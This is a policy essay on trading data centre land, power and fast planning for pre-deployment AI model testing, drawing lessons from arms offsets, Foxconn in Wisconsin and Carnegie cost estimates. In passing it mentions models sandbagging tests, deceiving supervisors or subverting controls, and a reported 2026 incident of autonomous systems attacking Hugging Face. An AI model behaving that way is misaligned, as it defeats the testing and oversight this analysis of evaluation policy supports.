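# Can governments trade infrastructure incentives for pre-deployment model access and safety commitments?

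## The proposed trade and the two things it combines

An AI data centre is a building or campus filled with the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. It needs land, a very large supply of electricity and permission to build. Governments influence access to all three, and some that want data centres have begun to consider what they could ask for in return.

In one possible trade, a government would offer a developer (a company that trains advanced models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) a site, a grid connection and a quick planning decision. In return, the developer would agree to let government testers check the safety of its new models before public release. This is called pre-deployment access. The testers would examine, for instance, how far a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people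 supervising it. Companies already grant some of this access voluntarily, including to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models.

The company that builds or runs a data centre (the operator) is often not the company that trains the models (the developer), so the firm that receives the grid connection may have no model to give the government access to. The developer may also be foreign, in which case it answers to its home state, whose export rules bind it, as well as to the host state where the data centre stands.

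There is no long record of trading power and land for model access, but arms buyers have long demanded side benefits from their suppliers, and their experience gives some idea of how such promises fare.

### How an offset works

An offset is a side benefit that an arms seller promises the buying country as a condition of the sale. *Defence Offsets* (Behera, 2015), a study of Indian and foreign practice, distinguishes direct offsets, which relate to the weapon itself, such as having the buyer's factories make some of the parts, from indirect ones, such as unrelated investment or help with exports. About 15 countries required offsets in the early 1970s, and 120 to 130 did by the time of the study. Between 1993 and 2011, American arms companies signed 830 export contracts that included offsets. The contracts were worth about $123 billion and the offsets about $84 billion.

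The contract normally sets the seller's obligation as a percentage of the price, with a deadline and a list of activities that count. The seller carries out some of those activities and reports them, and a government office records their value towards the obligation as offset credit. This credit can differ from the money the seller spent, partly because the government may apply a multiplier, a factor that increases the credit for activities it especially wants. Governments often favour technology transfer, which made up 60 per cent of the transactions with a multiplier above one that American companies reported for 2011.

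An invented example shows how far credit and money can drift apart. A country buys aircraft for $1 billion and requires an offset of 50 per cent, so the seller owes $500 million in credit. It earns the credit like this:

| Activity | Money spent | Multiplier | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from local factories | $200m | 1 | $200m |
| Training centre for engineers | $60m | 5 | $300m |
| Total | $260m | | $500m |

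The seller has met its obligation in full, and a minister can announce half a billion dollars of benefits from $260 million of spending. If the seller would have bought $120 million of those parts from the same factories anyway, only $140 million of that spending is new. Additionality means that a promised benefit would not have happened without the deal. According to Behera, governments hardly ever ask about it and normally accept business that would have taken place anyway as a valid offset.

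Suppose the seller spends only $50 million on the training centre. It earns $250 million in credit there instead of $300 million, which leaves it $50 million short at the deadline. The contract sets liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance and payable if a party breaks its promise) at 5 per cent of the shortfall, or $2.5 million. Finishing the training centre would have cost $10 million, so a seller that looks only at the money will pay the penalty.

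The buyer pays as well, because sellers put the cost of offsets into the price. Behera cites an estimate that administration alone costs 7 to 10 per cent of the contract's value, and Belgian experience in which all the costs together raised the price by as much as 20 to 30 per cent. On the invented contract, 20 per cent would be $200 million, which is more than the new business the contract brought in. The economists Jurgen Brauer and John Paul Dunne, whom Behera quotes, found no support in theory or evidence for the view that offsets yield net benefits. Defenders usually argue that the arms market is so uncompetitive that a buyer may as well use what bargaining power it has.

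In a deal over data centres, it also matters a good deal what access consists of. If a host state records the same credit, "one model tested", whether its staff had an afternoon with a chat window or two months with a model without safeguards, that credit bears little relation to what the state received.

### What testers can receive

With the most limited form of access, a tester types questions into the same chat interface that customers will use. This tests the finished product fairly but is a poor measure of what the model can do, since a refusal may only mean that the safeguards worked that time, and someone may later find a way round them. Testers therefore ask for versions with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside groups early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) and letting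 specialists in biology and cybersecurity test models with and without safeguards. Some experts worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. Several groups could also read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That text can expose sandbagging, where a model performs badly on purpose because it has detected a test.

The next kind of access is to internal documents and records. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, obtained access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It assessed whole companies on a regular cycle rather than waiting for product launches. Access alone is not enough, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face,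 noted in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testers also need expertise suited to the system, and if they test a model without its surrounding software, they may miss that software's effect, which can be large enough for a weaker model to outperform a stronger one.

How long before release testers get a model matters. If they get it three days before launch, they can run ready-made tests and not much else, and the developer has little room to act on the results. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint misses some of the most severe risks, because these can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public sees it. Its example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous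 systems attacked Hugging Face, which no test of a final version could have caught because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research also noted that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model. If that is right, a host state that negotiates only for access to each model before launch is asking for the wrong thing, or at least for too little.

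The last element is freedom to publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Such terms have some justification, because test results on dangerous capabilities can help people who would misuse them. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Outsiders therefore can't put much weight on a verdict of "safe" without seeing the evidence behind it.

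There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers should give evaluators "appropriate access". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the drafters never defined the phrase. A host state that copied the wording into a data centre agreement would have the same problem.

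### Deep access with no infrastructure deal

The deepest access that outsiders are known to have received came in late 2026, and no government offered land or power in exchange for it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and EconoTimes reported that Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

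OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

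*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. It takes no payment. It can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The public will therefore learn nothing directly about the unreleased models, which are the ones a host state would most want to know about.

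Transluce itself wrote that this was not comparable to the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same complaint. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees OpenAI has not pre-approved, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI into it, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

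Both companies acted amid public alarm over the Hugging Face attack, and both had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. This raises the additionality problem for a host state, because a government that gives up a scarce grid connection in exchange for testing access may be getting something that developers were already providing.

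A deal with a host state might still be worth something if it made access harder to withdraw, even if the access were no deeper. The existing access went to nonprofits and companies that the developers accepted, and the developers can end it when they wish. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Access to use, and other promises

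Many proposals for hosting data centres seek a guarantee that the host country's ministries, universities and firms may run the models, but never mention testing. Access to use a model is a reasonable thing to want, but it is different from access to test it. A health ministry with a thousand licences still can't see what the model does without its safeguards, and permission to test an early checkpoint doesn't include the right to use it in a hospital. An announcement of "access to frontier AI" can easily leave unclear which kind the developer has agreed to.

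Developers also do not fully control access to use their models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for "any foreign national", and the company cut off all customers to comply. RUSI took this as proof that allied users can lose a model overnight. An order worded that way would seem to cover a foreign government's testers too.

A state could ask for other commitments in place of testing or alongside it:

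- **Incident reporting.** The developer tells the government when a model does something dangerous or escapes its controls. The government depends on the company to notice and to own up, unless outsiders are on the premises. In his September 2026 pledge on embedded evaluators, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave them the reporting of incidents as one of their tasks.
- **Security standards.** The developer protects its models against theft to an agreed level. Someone has to inspect this, and an inspection in the host country covers only the servers there.
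- **Published safety policies.** The developer writes down which tests it runs and which results would make it hold a model back. Anyone can check that the document exists. It is much harder to check whether the company follows it.

None of these includes the power to stop a release, and neither does any form of testing access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A government that wants a say in the release has to ask for that separately.

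### Five questions, and the meaning of "reliably"

The same five questions can be put to an arms contract and to a data centre agreement:

1. What did the government give?
2. What did the company promise?
3. Who measured whether the company delivered?
4. What was the penalty for failing?
5. What happened?

A government can rely on a promise if the company keeps it even when doing so goes against the company's interests. Most promises of access are easy to make at signing but harder to keep later, when a test result threatens to delay a launch, a rival is a few weeks behind, the company's home government objects, or the evidence contains trade secrets.

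Trade secrets have already limited outside scrutiny of an AI developer once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic had promised the committee nothing, so it broke no promise. To get such evidence, a host state would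 have needed a right to see it, agreed in writing beforehand, and a penalty for refusal larger than the secret's value to the company.

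## What sites, power and planning speed are worth, before and after they are given

A company will make a burdensome promise in return for a grid connection only if the connection is worth more to it than what it gives up, and only if no other government offers the same thing on easier terms. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which tries to estimate what such offers are worth. The paper models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

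### What a year's delay costs

The calculation covers the data centre owner's costs and revenue over twelve years. The owner pays for chips and servers, construction, electrical systems, cooling, on-site generators, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. Its revenue is what the chips would earn if it rented them out, starting at $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 and assuming that customers use them 70 per cent of the time. Rents fall as newer chips come on sale, and the owner replaces its chips every four years. The calculation adds the business's value after year twelve and discounts future money at about 6 per cent a year. The result for an American facility is roughly $10 billion.

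Time to power, the time from a project's approval to its chips running, matters most of the things a government can influence. The table shows how much value the American facility would lose from various changes.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| State tax incentives end | $338m |
| Three-month delay | about $178m |
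| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with 60 per cent of it passed on to the buyer | $172m |

A facility of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity, or more than $2 billion a year. The loss from opening a year late is only $550 million because the owner also buys its chips late, and most of the income is delayed rather than lost. Discounting alone produces nearly the same loss: at 6 per cent, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion today, which is $570 million less.

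The true cost is probably higher for a leading developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the advantage of getting computing power early compounds, because a developer that trains a better model sooner wins customers and gets better tools for building the next one. A calculation based on rental prices leaves out these gains.

### Why a faster Britain may gain no leverage

The study puts average time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure is the midpoint between the time for a project that waits for the grid and the time for one that starts on its own gas generators. In the United States, the first takes 30 months and the second takes 18.

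These estimates are rough. The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in the American one and moderate-to-low confidence in the others, for which they sometimes relied on a few past projects and their own judgement. They usually measure time from when a company announces a project. By then it normally has its permit, so the estimates leave out the first round of planning and land permits. That is a serious gap for a government whose main offer is a quicker planning decision. The results also change unevenly from month to month because the calculation discounts money year by year. For example, a three-month delay costs nearly a third as much as a full-year delay. And 100 megawatts, though large, is no longer enough to train the most advanced models.

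With those cautions, suppose Britain fast-tracked a project and saved it ten months. At the American rate of $550 million a year, the time saved would be worth about $458 million (10/12 × $550 million). But ten months is also exactly the gap between Britain and the United States, so the offer's value depends on where else the company could build.

| Time to power in Britain | Gain over an ordinary British project | Gain over an ordinary US project |
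|---|---|---|
| 34 months | none | −$458m |
| 24 months | $458m | none |
| 18 months | $733m | $275m |

A British minister could truthfully say that the fast lane was worth $458 million, but it would only match the speed already available in Texas. A company with a site available there would have no reason, on grounds of speed, to promise anything in return. Britain would have to get below 24 months to give that company such a reason.

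Some companies need British capacity whatever happens in Texas, for instance because their customers' data must stay in the country. The middle column applies to these companies, and the government has leverage over them. That leverage could also grow without Britain doing anything. Legislators in several American states have proposed bills to block new data centres, and in the Carnegie calculation a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

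### Rival hosts

Other governments are competing with incentives of their own. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt facility more than half a billion dollars. France has identified twelve sites that already have land permits, and four near power stations where a company could connect to the grid almost immediately. The Nordic countries offer various mixes of low-tax energy, fast permits and grid investment.

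The differences between hosts are fairly small because about 80 per cent of the upfront cost is computing equipment, which sells at similar prices everywhere. The UAE's advantage over the United States is 3.5 per cent of life-cycle value, or about $350 million on a $10 billion facility. A company that would pay more than that to avoid a safety commitment demanded by the UAE would do better to build in America, provided it could find a site there. The ranking is also unstable, since India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A host that bargains for several years of model access may therefore lose its advantage long before the agreement runs out.

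Nobody has published an estimate of how much of a burden testing access is for a developer. Since companies already grant some access for nothing in return, the basic kind must be a fairly small burden, and a host could probably get that much written into an agreement. If a host asks for deep access and the right to publish the results, a rival host that asks for nothing becomes more attractive. Hosts could stop undercutting one another by all asking for the same terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies adopt common rules on third-party testing, though mainly to spare developers a patchwork of requirements.

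### The company that wants the power may have no model

A government grants a grid connection to whoever builds or runs the site. In the UAE's Stargate project, the Emirati company G42 builds the data centre, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. At Microsoft's new campus in Wisconsin, Microsoft owns the chips, and the likely users are OpenAI and Microsoft itself, according to *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory.

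A data center operator can promise to guard the chips, tell the government who its customers are and let inspectors in. It cannot hand over a customer's unreleased model, because the model belongs to the customer. It could agree to rent only to developers that have signed a testing agreement, but that would shrink its market, and developers that disliked the condition could rent elsewhere.

A developer that does sign may still train and test its models in another country and use the host's data centre only to answer customers' questions. In that case, none of the work a safety tester wants to see happens in the host country. The bargain is simplest with a company that both develops models and runs data centres, such as Google, which holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

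### How much a host can ask for

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that governments that can actually shorten approvals will have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike with data center developers", and that countries that supply the infrastructure will have a substantial say over which safety evaluations models must pass. An Australian proposal to trade approvals for model access uses similar reasoning. But by "data center developers", Phillips-Robins and colleagues mean the companies that build the sites. Those companies can meet the conditions the paper suggests for faster approval themselves, such as using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades and being willing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Safety evaluations would also require an AI developer to take part in the deal, and the paper doesn't explain how the host government would secure that.

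Hosting abroad could also help a developer bargain with US authorities. A company whose data centres are all in the United States has few alternatives if a state blocks construction or the federal government makes demands. Foreign sites would give it somewhere to expand and give foreign governments a reason to take its side, so developers should value those sites for more than the time they save. This argument seems right about local opposition, but it is weaker against the federal government, whose export rules also apply to the company's operations abroad. A data centre in London or Abu Dhabi would not have protected Anthropic from the June 2026 order against foreign access to its newest models.

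In his 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that most middle powers (countries other than the United States and China) will gain much from data centres. A country might want enough computing power to run a few sensitive services at home, to run all its AI services, to train specialised models or to train frontier ones. Each aim needs different chips, security and planning, and Leicht found that most governments were buying capacity without having chosen among them. Even a country that could run all its own AI services would regularly have to import new chips and models, so it would remain dependent on the same suppliers.

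A more ambitious aim is to become an "AI oil state", which exports so much computing power that it can influence world supply. Leicht uses a yardstick of about 5 per cent of the world total, roughly the share of oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. The Carnegie paper likewise argues that a government with a single-digit percentage share could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline. The disagreement is over which countries can reach this position. Leicht estimated that the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects would together supply perhaps 2 per cent in early 2027, and thought that only the UAE, and possibly Saudi Arabia, was well placed to go further.

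Leicht was writing about national strategy, not safety testing. Safety testing is a much smaller request than a say in world supply, so a host with less to offer might well get it. But a company that doesn't need a country's data centre has little reason to grant even a small request it dislikes.

### What the fastest host obtained

The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie ranking, and it has had the chance to bargain. In May 2025 it agreed to host Stargate UAE, the first part of OpenAI's data centre programme outside the United States, on a planned ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It contributed the land, the power and, through G42, the construction. It also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites.

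In return, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE would get a 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. It would also be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide and would get help using OpenAI's tools in government, energy, healthcare and education. These terms all concern the use of AI, and the announcement mentions no right to test unreleased models.

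The UAE did make security commitments to the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) records that the UAE would take stringent measures to prevent the diversion of chips, and that the two governments would tighten checks on who uses the computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The United States, the home state that controlled the chips, obtained these safeguards from the UAE, the host state.

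Washington then released the chips slowly. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the first licences went only to American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments. G42 had to wait until November 2025 for approval to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that this approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that those chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, a fiftieth of the planned campus. The UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips only in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

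The UAE may never have asked for testing access, so we can't conclude that it could not have obtained it. It lacked chips and used its bargaining power to seek them. A host with a safety institute and different priorities might obtain testing access with the same assets.

The UAE may also have lost its lead. Its 22-month figure predates the war, and Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres there in March 2026. If a long conflict delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Carnegie calculation would put the UAE sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller, better-protected sites, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. OpenAI has still kept expanding there. *OpenAI expands Abu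 Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported new agreements in November, and talks with funds in the region about joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A host that also invests has a second source of influence that doesn't depend on construction speed.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

Before construction, a host government can still give the site to someone else. Once it has paid for the land and roads, the company has yet to deliver its side of the deal. This happened in Wisconsin with the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, on land where Microsoft's AI campus now stands.

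In 2017 Foxconn agreed to invest $10 billion in a display factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and to create 13,000 jobs. The state promised up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, or about $219,000 for each promised job. Local incentives and new roads raised the total public commitment to more than $4 billion.

Foxconn would get the state's credits only after it had hired people and invested. It hired too few people, and the state's development agency, the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), refused to pay, according to PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn*. State auditors also had to review how WEDC verified the company's claims each year for five years, according to the Wisconsin Legislature.

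In 2021 Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced the contract. The new one offered up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs and an investment of about $670 million, according to FOX6 News' *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million*. It also contained a clawback, a term that lets a government recover an incentive if the recipient fails to perform. The state could recover everything it had paid if Foxconn defaulted.

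The governor's announcement, carried by Urban Milwaukee as *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*, counted the difference between the old and new maximum credits as a saving. The economist Michael Farren objected in an interview with WPR, the state's public radio network, that Foxconn was not meeting the old terms and so would have received no credits under them, whereas the new contract let it qualify with only 80 per cent of the promised jobs. Farren's arithmetic was right. Wisconsin was never likely to pay the $2.77 billion, and the renegotiation lowered the terms to a level Foxconn could meet.

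Foxconn then met most of those terms. By the end of 2024, WEDC (2025) had verified nearly $717 million of investment and 1,242 jobs, for which the company earned $62.9 million. In November 2025 the agency raised the ceiling on the company's incentives to $96 million in return for 1,374 more jobs.

The village and the county could not wait for Foxconn to perform, because nobody can build a factory without land, roads and water. They set up a special tax district with a budget of $911 million, borrowed to buy land and build infrastructure, and planned to repay the debt from the extra property tax the factory would bring. The *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial adviser, shows that the village and the county owed about $350 million by the end of 2018, long before it was clear what Foxconn would build.

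They did have some protection. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Development Fact Sheet* lists a $60 million payment from Foxconn towards land, a state pledge to back 40 per cent of the local debt, and a guarantee that Foxconn would pay as if its property had added $1.4 billion in taxable value, "regardless of what is built". The property fell short of that value, and *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026) puts Foxconn's resulting payments at nearly $30 million since 2024. The guarantee worked because it specified a sum of money and rested on a property valuation that Foxconn did not control, whereas a promise of "appropriate access" to an AI model has neither feature.

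Microsoft's arrival did more to repair local finances. In 2023 it agreed to buy 315 acres for just over $50 million, then about 1,000 acres more, and it guaranteed another $1.4 billion of property value by 2028. Local officials could not simply reassign the land because Foxconn still held rights over it. According to Racine County's summary of the first sale, Foxconn had to release those rights and received the proceeds, less costs, as partial repayment of the money it had advanced for land. An AI developer that fell behind on its testing promises could likewise keep a site or grid connection that the government wanted to offer to someone else.

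A grid connection is more like Mount Pleasant's roads than Wisconsin's tax credits. A government can hold back a credit until the company performs, but a data centre can't run until it has power. Unless the government releases that power in stages, it gives up most of its leverage on the first day. Tax credits are the easiest incentive to make conditional, but the Carnegie figures suggest that companies value speed much more.

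### When the chips hold the company in place

Construction can strengthen a government's leverage over a company. Economists who study foreign investment describe an "obsolescing bargain", in which an investor can demand good terms until it has built its mine or factory, but then loses bargaining power because it can't move what it has built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centres in the country than with one that serves the country from abroad.

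Microsoft (2026) announced in June that its first Mount Pleasant data centre was fully operational, and Epoch AI estimates that the company has already invested $14 billion there and will have invested nearly $86 billion by mid-2028. Microsoft still needs local approval to expand. In September it gave up a $5 million annual incentive so that the money could go towards property tax relief (FOX6 News, *Mount Pleasant data center*, 2026). A few weeks later, village planners backed a revised plan for more than 5.8 million square feet (Casey, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, 2026). Whether or not the two were connected, a company that wants its next permit has a reason to keep local officials happy. But $5 million a year is very little compared with $14 billion, and companies give up money more readily than control over their models.

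A host could in principle threaten to cut the power. Even a 100-megawatt site has nearly $200 million a month at stake, so the company would take the threat seriously, but every other investor would notice it too. Leicht calls it "strategic suicide" for a host to renege on its deals and seize imported chips, at least in ordinary times, and switching them off over a disputed safety test would carry some of the same risk. Chips also tie a company to the host less than a mine would, because they lose value within a few years, their owner can ship them elsewhere if it has a powered building to put them in, and the host will need the home state's permission to import the next generation.

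The capital may also belong to a company other than the one developing the models. At Mount Pleasant, Microsoft owns the chips. If OpenAI trains its models there, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it does so as a customer, so the $14 billion gives the village leverage over Microsoft but not over OpenAI.

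## India's defence offsets: large promises and small penalties

In an arms purchase, the company that receives the government's money also makes the offset promise. At Mount Pleasant, by contrast, one company owns the chips and another owns the models. An arms buyer should therefore have more leverage than most data centre hosts. India has tried to use that leverage since 2005. It has signed 56 or 57 offset contracts (official counts differ), and its auditors, ministers and parliamentary committees have published enough to trace what happened to the promises.

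### What sellers had to promise

The policy originally covered military imports costing more than Rs 300 crore (Rs 3 billion), or about $35 million according to South Asian Herald's *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul*. The foreign seller had to invest at least 30 per cent of the purchase price in India, according to ThePrint's *CAG report flags vendors’ ‘dilly-dallying’ on offsets deals, cites Rafale as example*. It could do this by buying goods or services from Indian companies, investing in them, or transferring technology. The policy aimed to foster internationally competitive companies and strengthen Indian research and design, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Offset Guidelines*.

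Under the current rules, which the ministry described to parliament's Standing Committee on Defence in early 2026, sellers choose their own Indian partners and mix of activities, with multipliers of up to four for the technology India most wants. They report their activities through an online portal. The ministry's Defence Offset Management Wing monitors the reports, and the Controller General of Defence Accounts assesses how much of the activity is eligible. The offset contract lasts as long as the purchase contract, including the warranty, and the ministry can extend it by up to two years. India may therefore have received and paid for its weapons well before the last of the offset falls due.

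### What the national auditor found in 2020

In September 2020 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), presented parliament with an audit of the policy. NewsClick noted that the full report did not go online at the time, and most press coverage relied on the auditor's short statement.

Between 2005 and March 2018, India's defence ministry signed 46 offset contracts worth Rs 66,427 crore, or about $9 billion. By December 2018, sellers should have delivered Rs 19,223 crore of this. They had claimed credit for Rs 11,396 crore, and the ministry had accepted Rs 5,457 crore of that. It had rejected most of the other claims because they did not comply with the contracts or the procurement rules.

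| Position in December 2018 | Rs crore | Share of amount due | Share of everything promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised in 46 contracts | 66,427 | | 100% |
| Due | 19,223 | 100% | 29% |
| Claimed by sellers | 11,396 | 59% | 17% |
| Accepted by the ministry | 5,457 | 28% | 8% |

The more favourable figure in this table, 59 per cent, relies on the sellers' own claims about what they had delivered, and the ministry disputed about half of those claims. The 8 per cent figure is too harsh, since most of the promised work was not yet due. Mathew (2020), in *Defence offset policy performance dismal*, similarly compared the sellers' claims with the full Rs 66,427 crore, but noted that the sellers had until 2024 to deliver the rest.

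The best estimate is that India had received 28 per cent of what sellers owed it by then. We can infer little from this about how much India benefited, because accepted credit doesn't prove that sellers did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The auditor concluded that the policy's objectives "remain largely unachieved" (Grevatt, *Indian MoD urged to review offset implementation*).

### Sellers bought parts and kept their technology

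Sellers under the audited contracts planned to meet 90 per cent of their obligations, by value, through direct purchases from Indian companies, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). The auditor's figures in The Federal's *Rafale makers did not deliver on offset clause, says CAG* indicate that foreign investment accounted for only 3.5 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *Dassault yet to meet offset obligations under Rafale deal* reports that the auditor found no case of a foreign seller transferring high technology to Indian industry.

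An aircraft maker has to buy its parts somewhere, so buying some of them in India may cost it little, but giving away technology can create a competitor. Amit Cowshish, a former financial adviser on acquisitions at the ministry, argued in The Wire's *PAC's Retrospective Examination of Defence Offsets Seems Odd* (2026) that offsets were never likely to produce cutting-edge technology, because manufacturers won't give up their most sensitive intellectual property just to meet an offset obligation. South Asian Herald reported that several of the sellers' technology offers to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, were unsuitable or involved technology that India already had.

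The purchases still did some good. The ministry says offset projects helped build Indian capabilities in titanium forging, advanced composites and precision machining, and more than 350 Indian companies have registered as offset partners. Nobody has shown how much of this work would have gone to India anyway. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which reviewed the policy in July 2026, said some products on the list of eligible purchases could remain commercially viable without support and recommended removing them from the list.

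An unreleased AI model is much more like an engine maker's technology than an aircraft part. India's experience suggests that a developer would avoid giving testers access to its models if a data centre agreement let it create jobs or fund university research instead.

### The Rafale contract

India's largest test of the policy was its purchase of 36 Rafale fighters from France in September 2016, for 7.8 billion euros, or about Rs 59,000 crore. The offset was 50 per cent of the price, or about Rs 29,500 crore, equal to about 44 per cent of the value of all 46 contracts in the audit. ThePrint's *India’s defence offset contracts are in shambles, need a revamp* reports that India insisted on keeping the rate from an earlier fighter tender, although the French argued that no previous deal between governments had required an offset.

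Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, and MBDA, which supplies its missiles, proposed in September 2015 to meet 30 per cent of their offset obligation by offering high technology to DRDO. DRDO wanted help with the Kaveri, an engine it was developing for India's light combat aircraft. Five years later, the auditor wrote that the seller had still not confirmed the transfer. The talks had run into difficulty over price. According to ThePrint, Safran, which makes the Rafale's engine, said in 2020 that it remained committed and had restarted negotiations.

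The companies seem to have offered "high technology" before the two sides had agreed what that technology was or what it would cost. The aircraft, by contrast, had a fixed specification and price, and India was expecting its second batch in October 2020, while the engine talks were still unresolved.

The ministry eventually penalised some of the companies. Defense News' *Indian government clashes with foreign defense sector over offset demands* lists MBDA and Safran among the companies penalised over the Rafale purchase. It also lists a penalty for Dassault, but over an older contract to upgrade Mirage aircraft.

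### How the 5 per cent penalty works

When a seller misses its target for a year, the ministry can charge it a penalty of 5 per cent of the shortfall. The seller must still make up the shortfall, which the ministry spreads over the remaining years of the contract.

Suppose a company owes $100 million of offsets over five years, in equal parts, and delivers none of them. If the ministry spreads each missed amount evenly, the penalties are as follows.

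| Year | Owed that year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | $1.0m |
| 2 | $25m | $1.25m |
| 3 | $33.3m | $1.67m |
| 4 | $50m | $2.5m |
| 5 | $100m | $5.0m |
| Total | | $11.4m |

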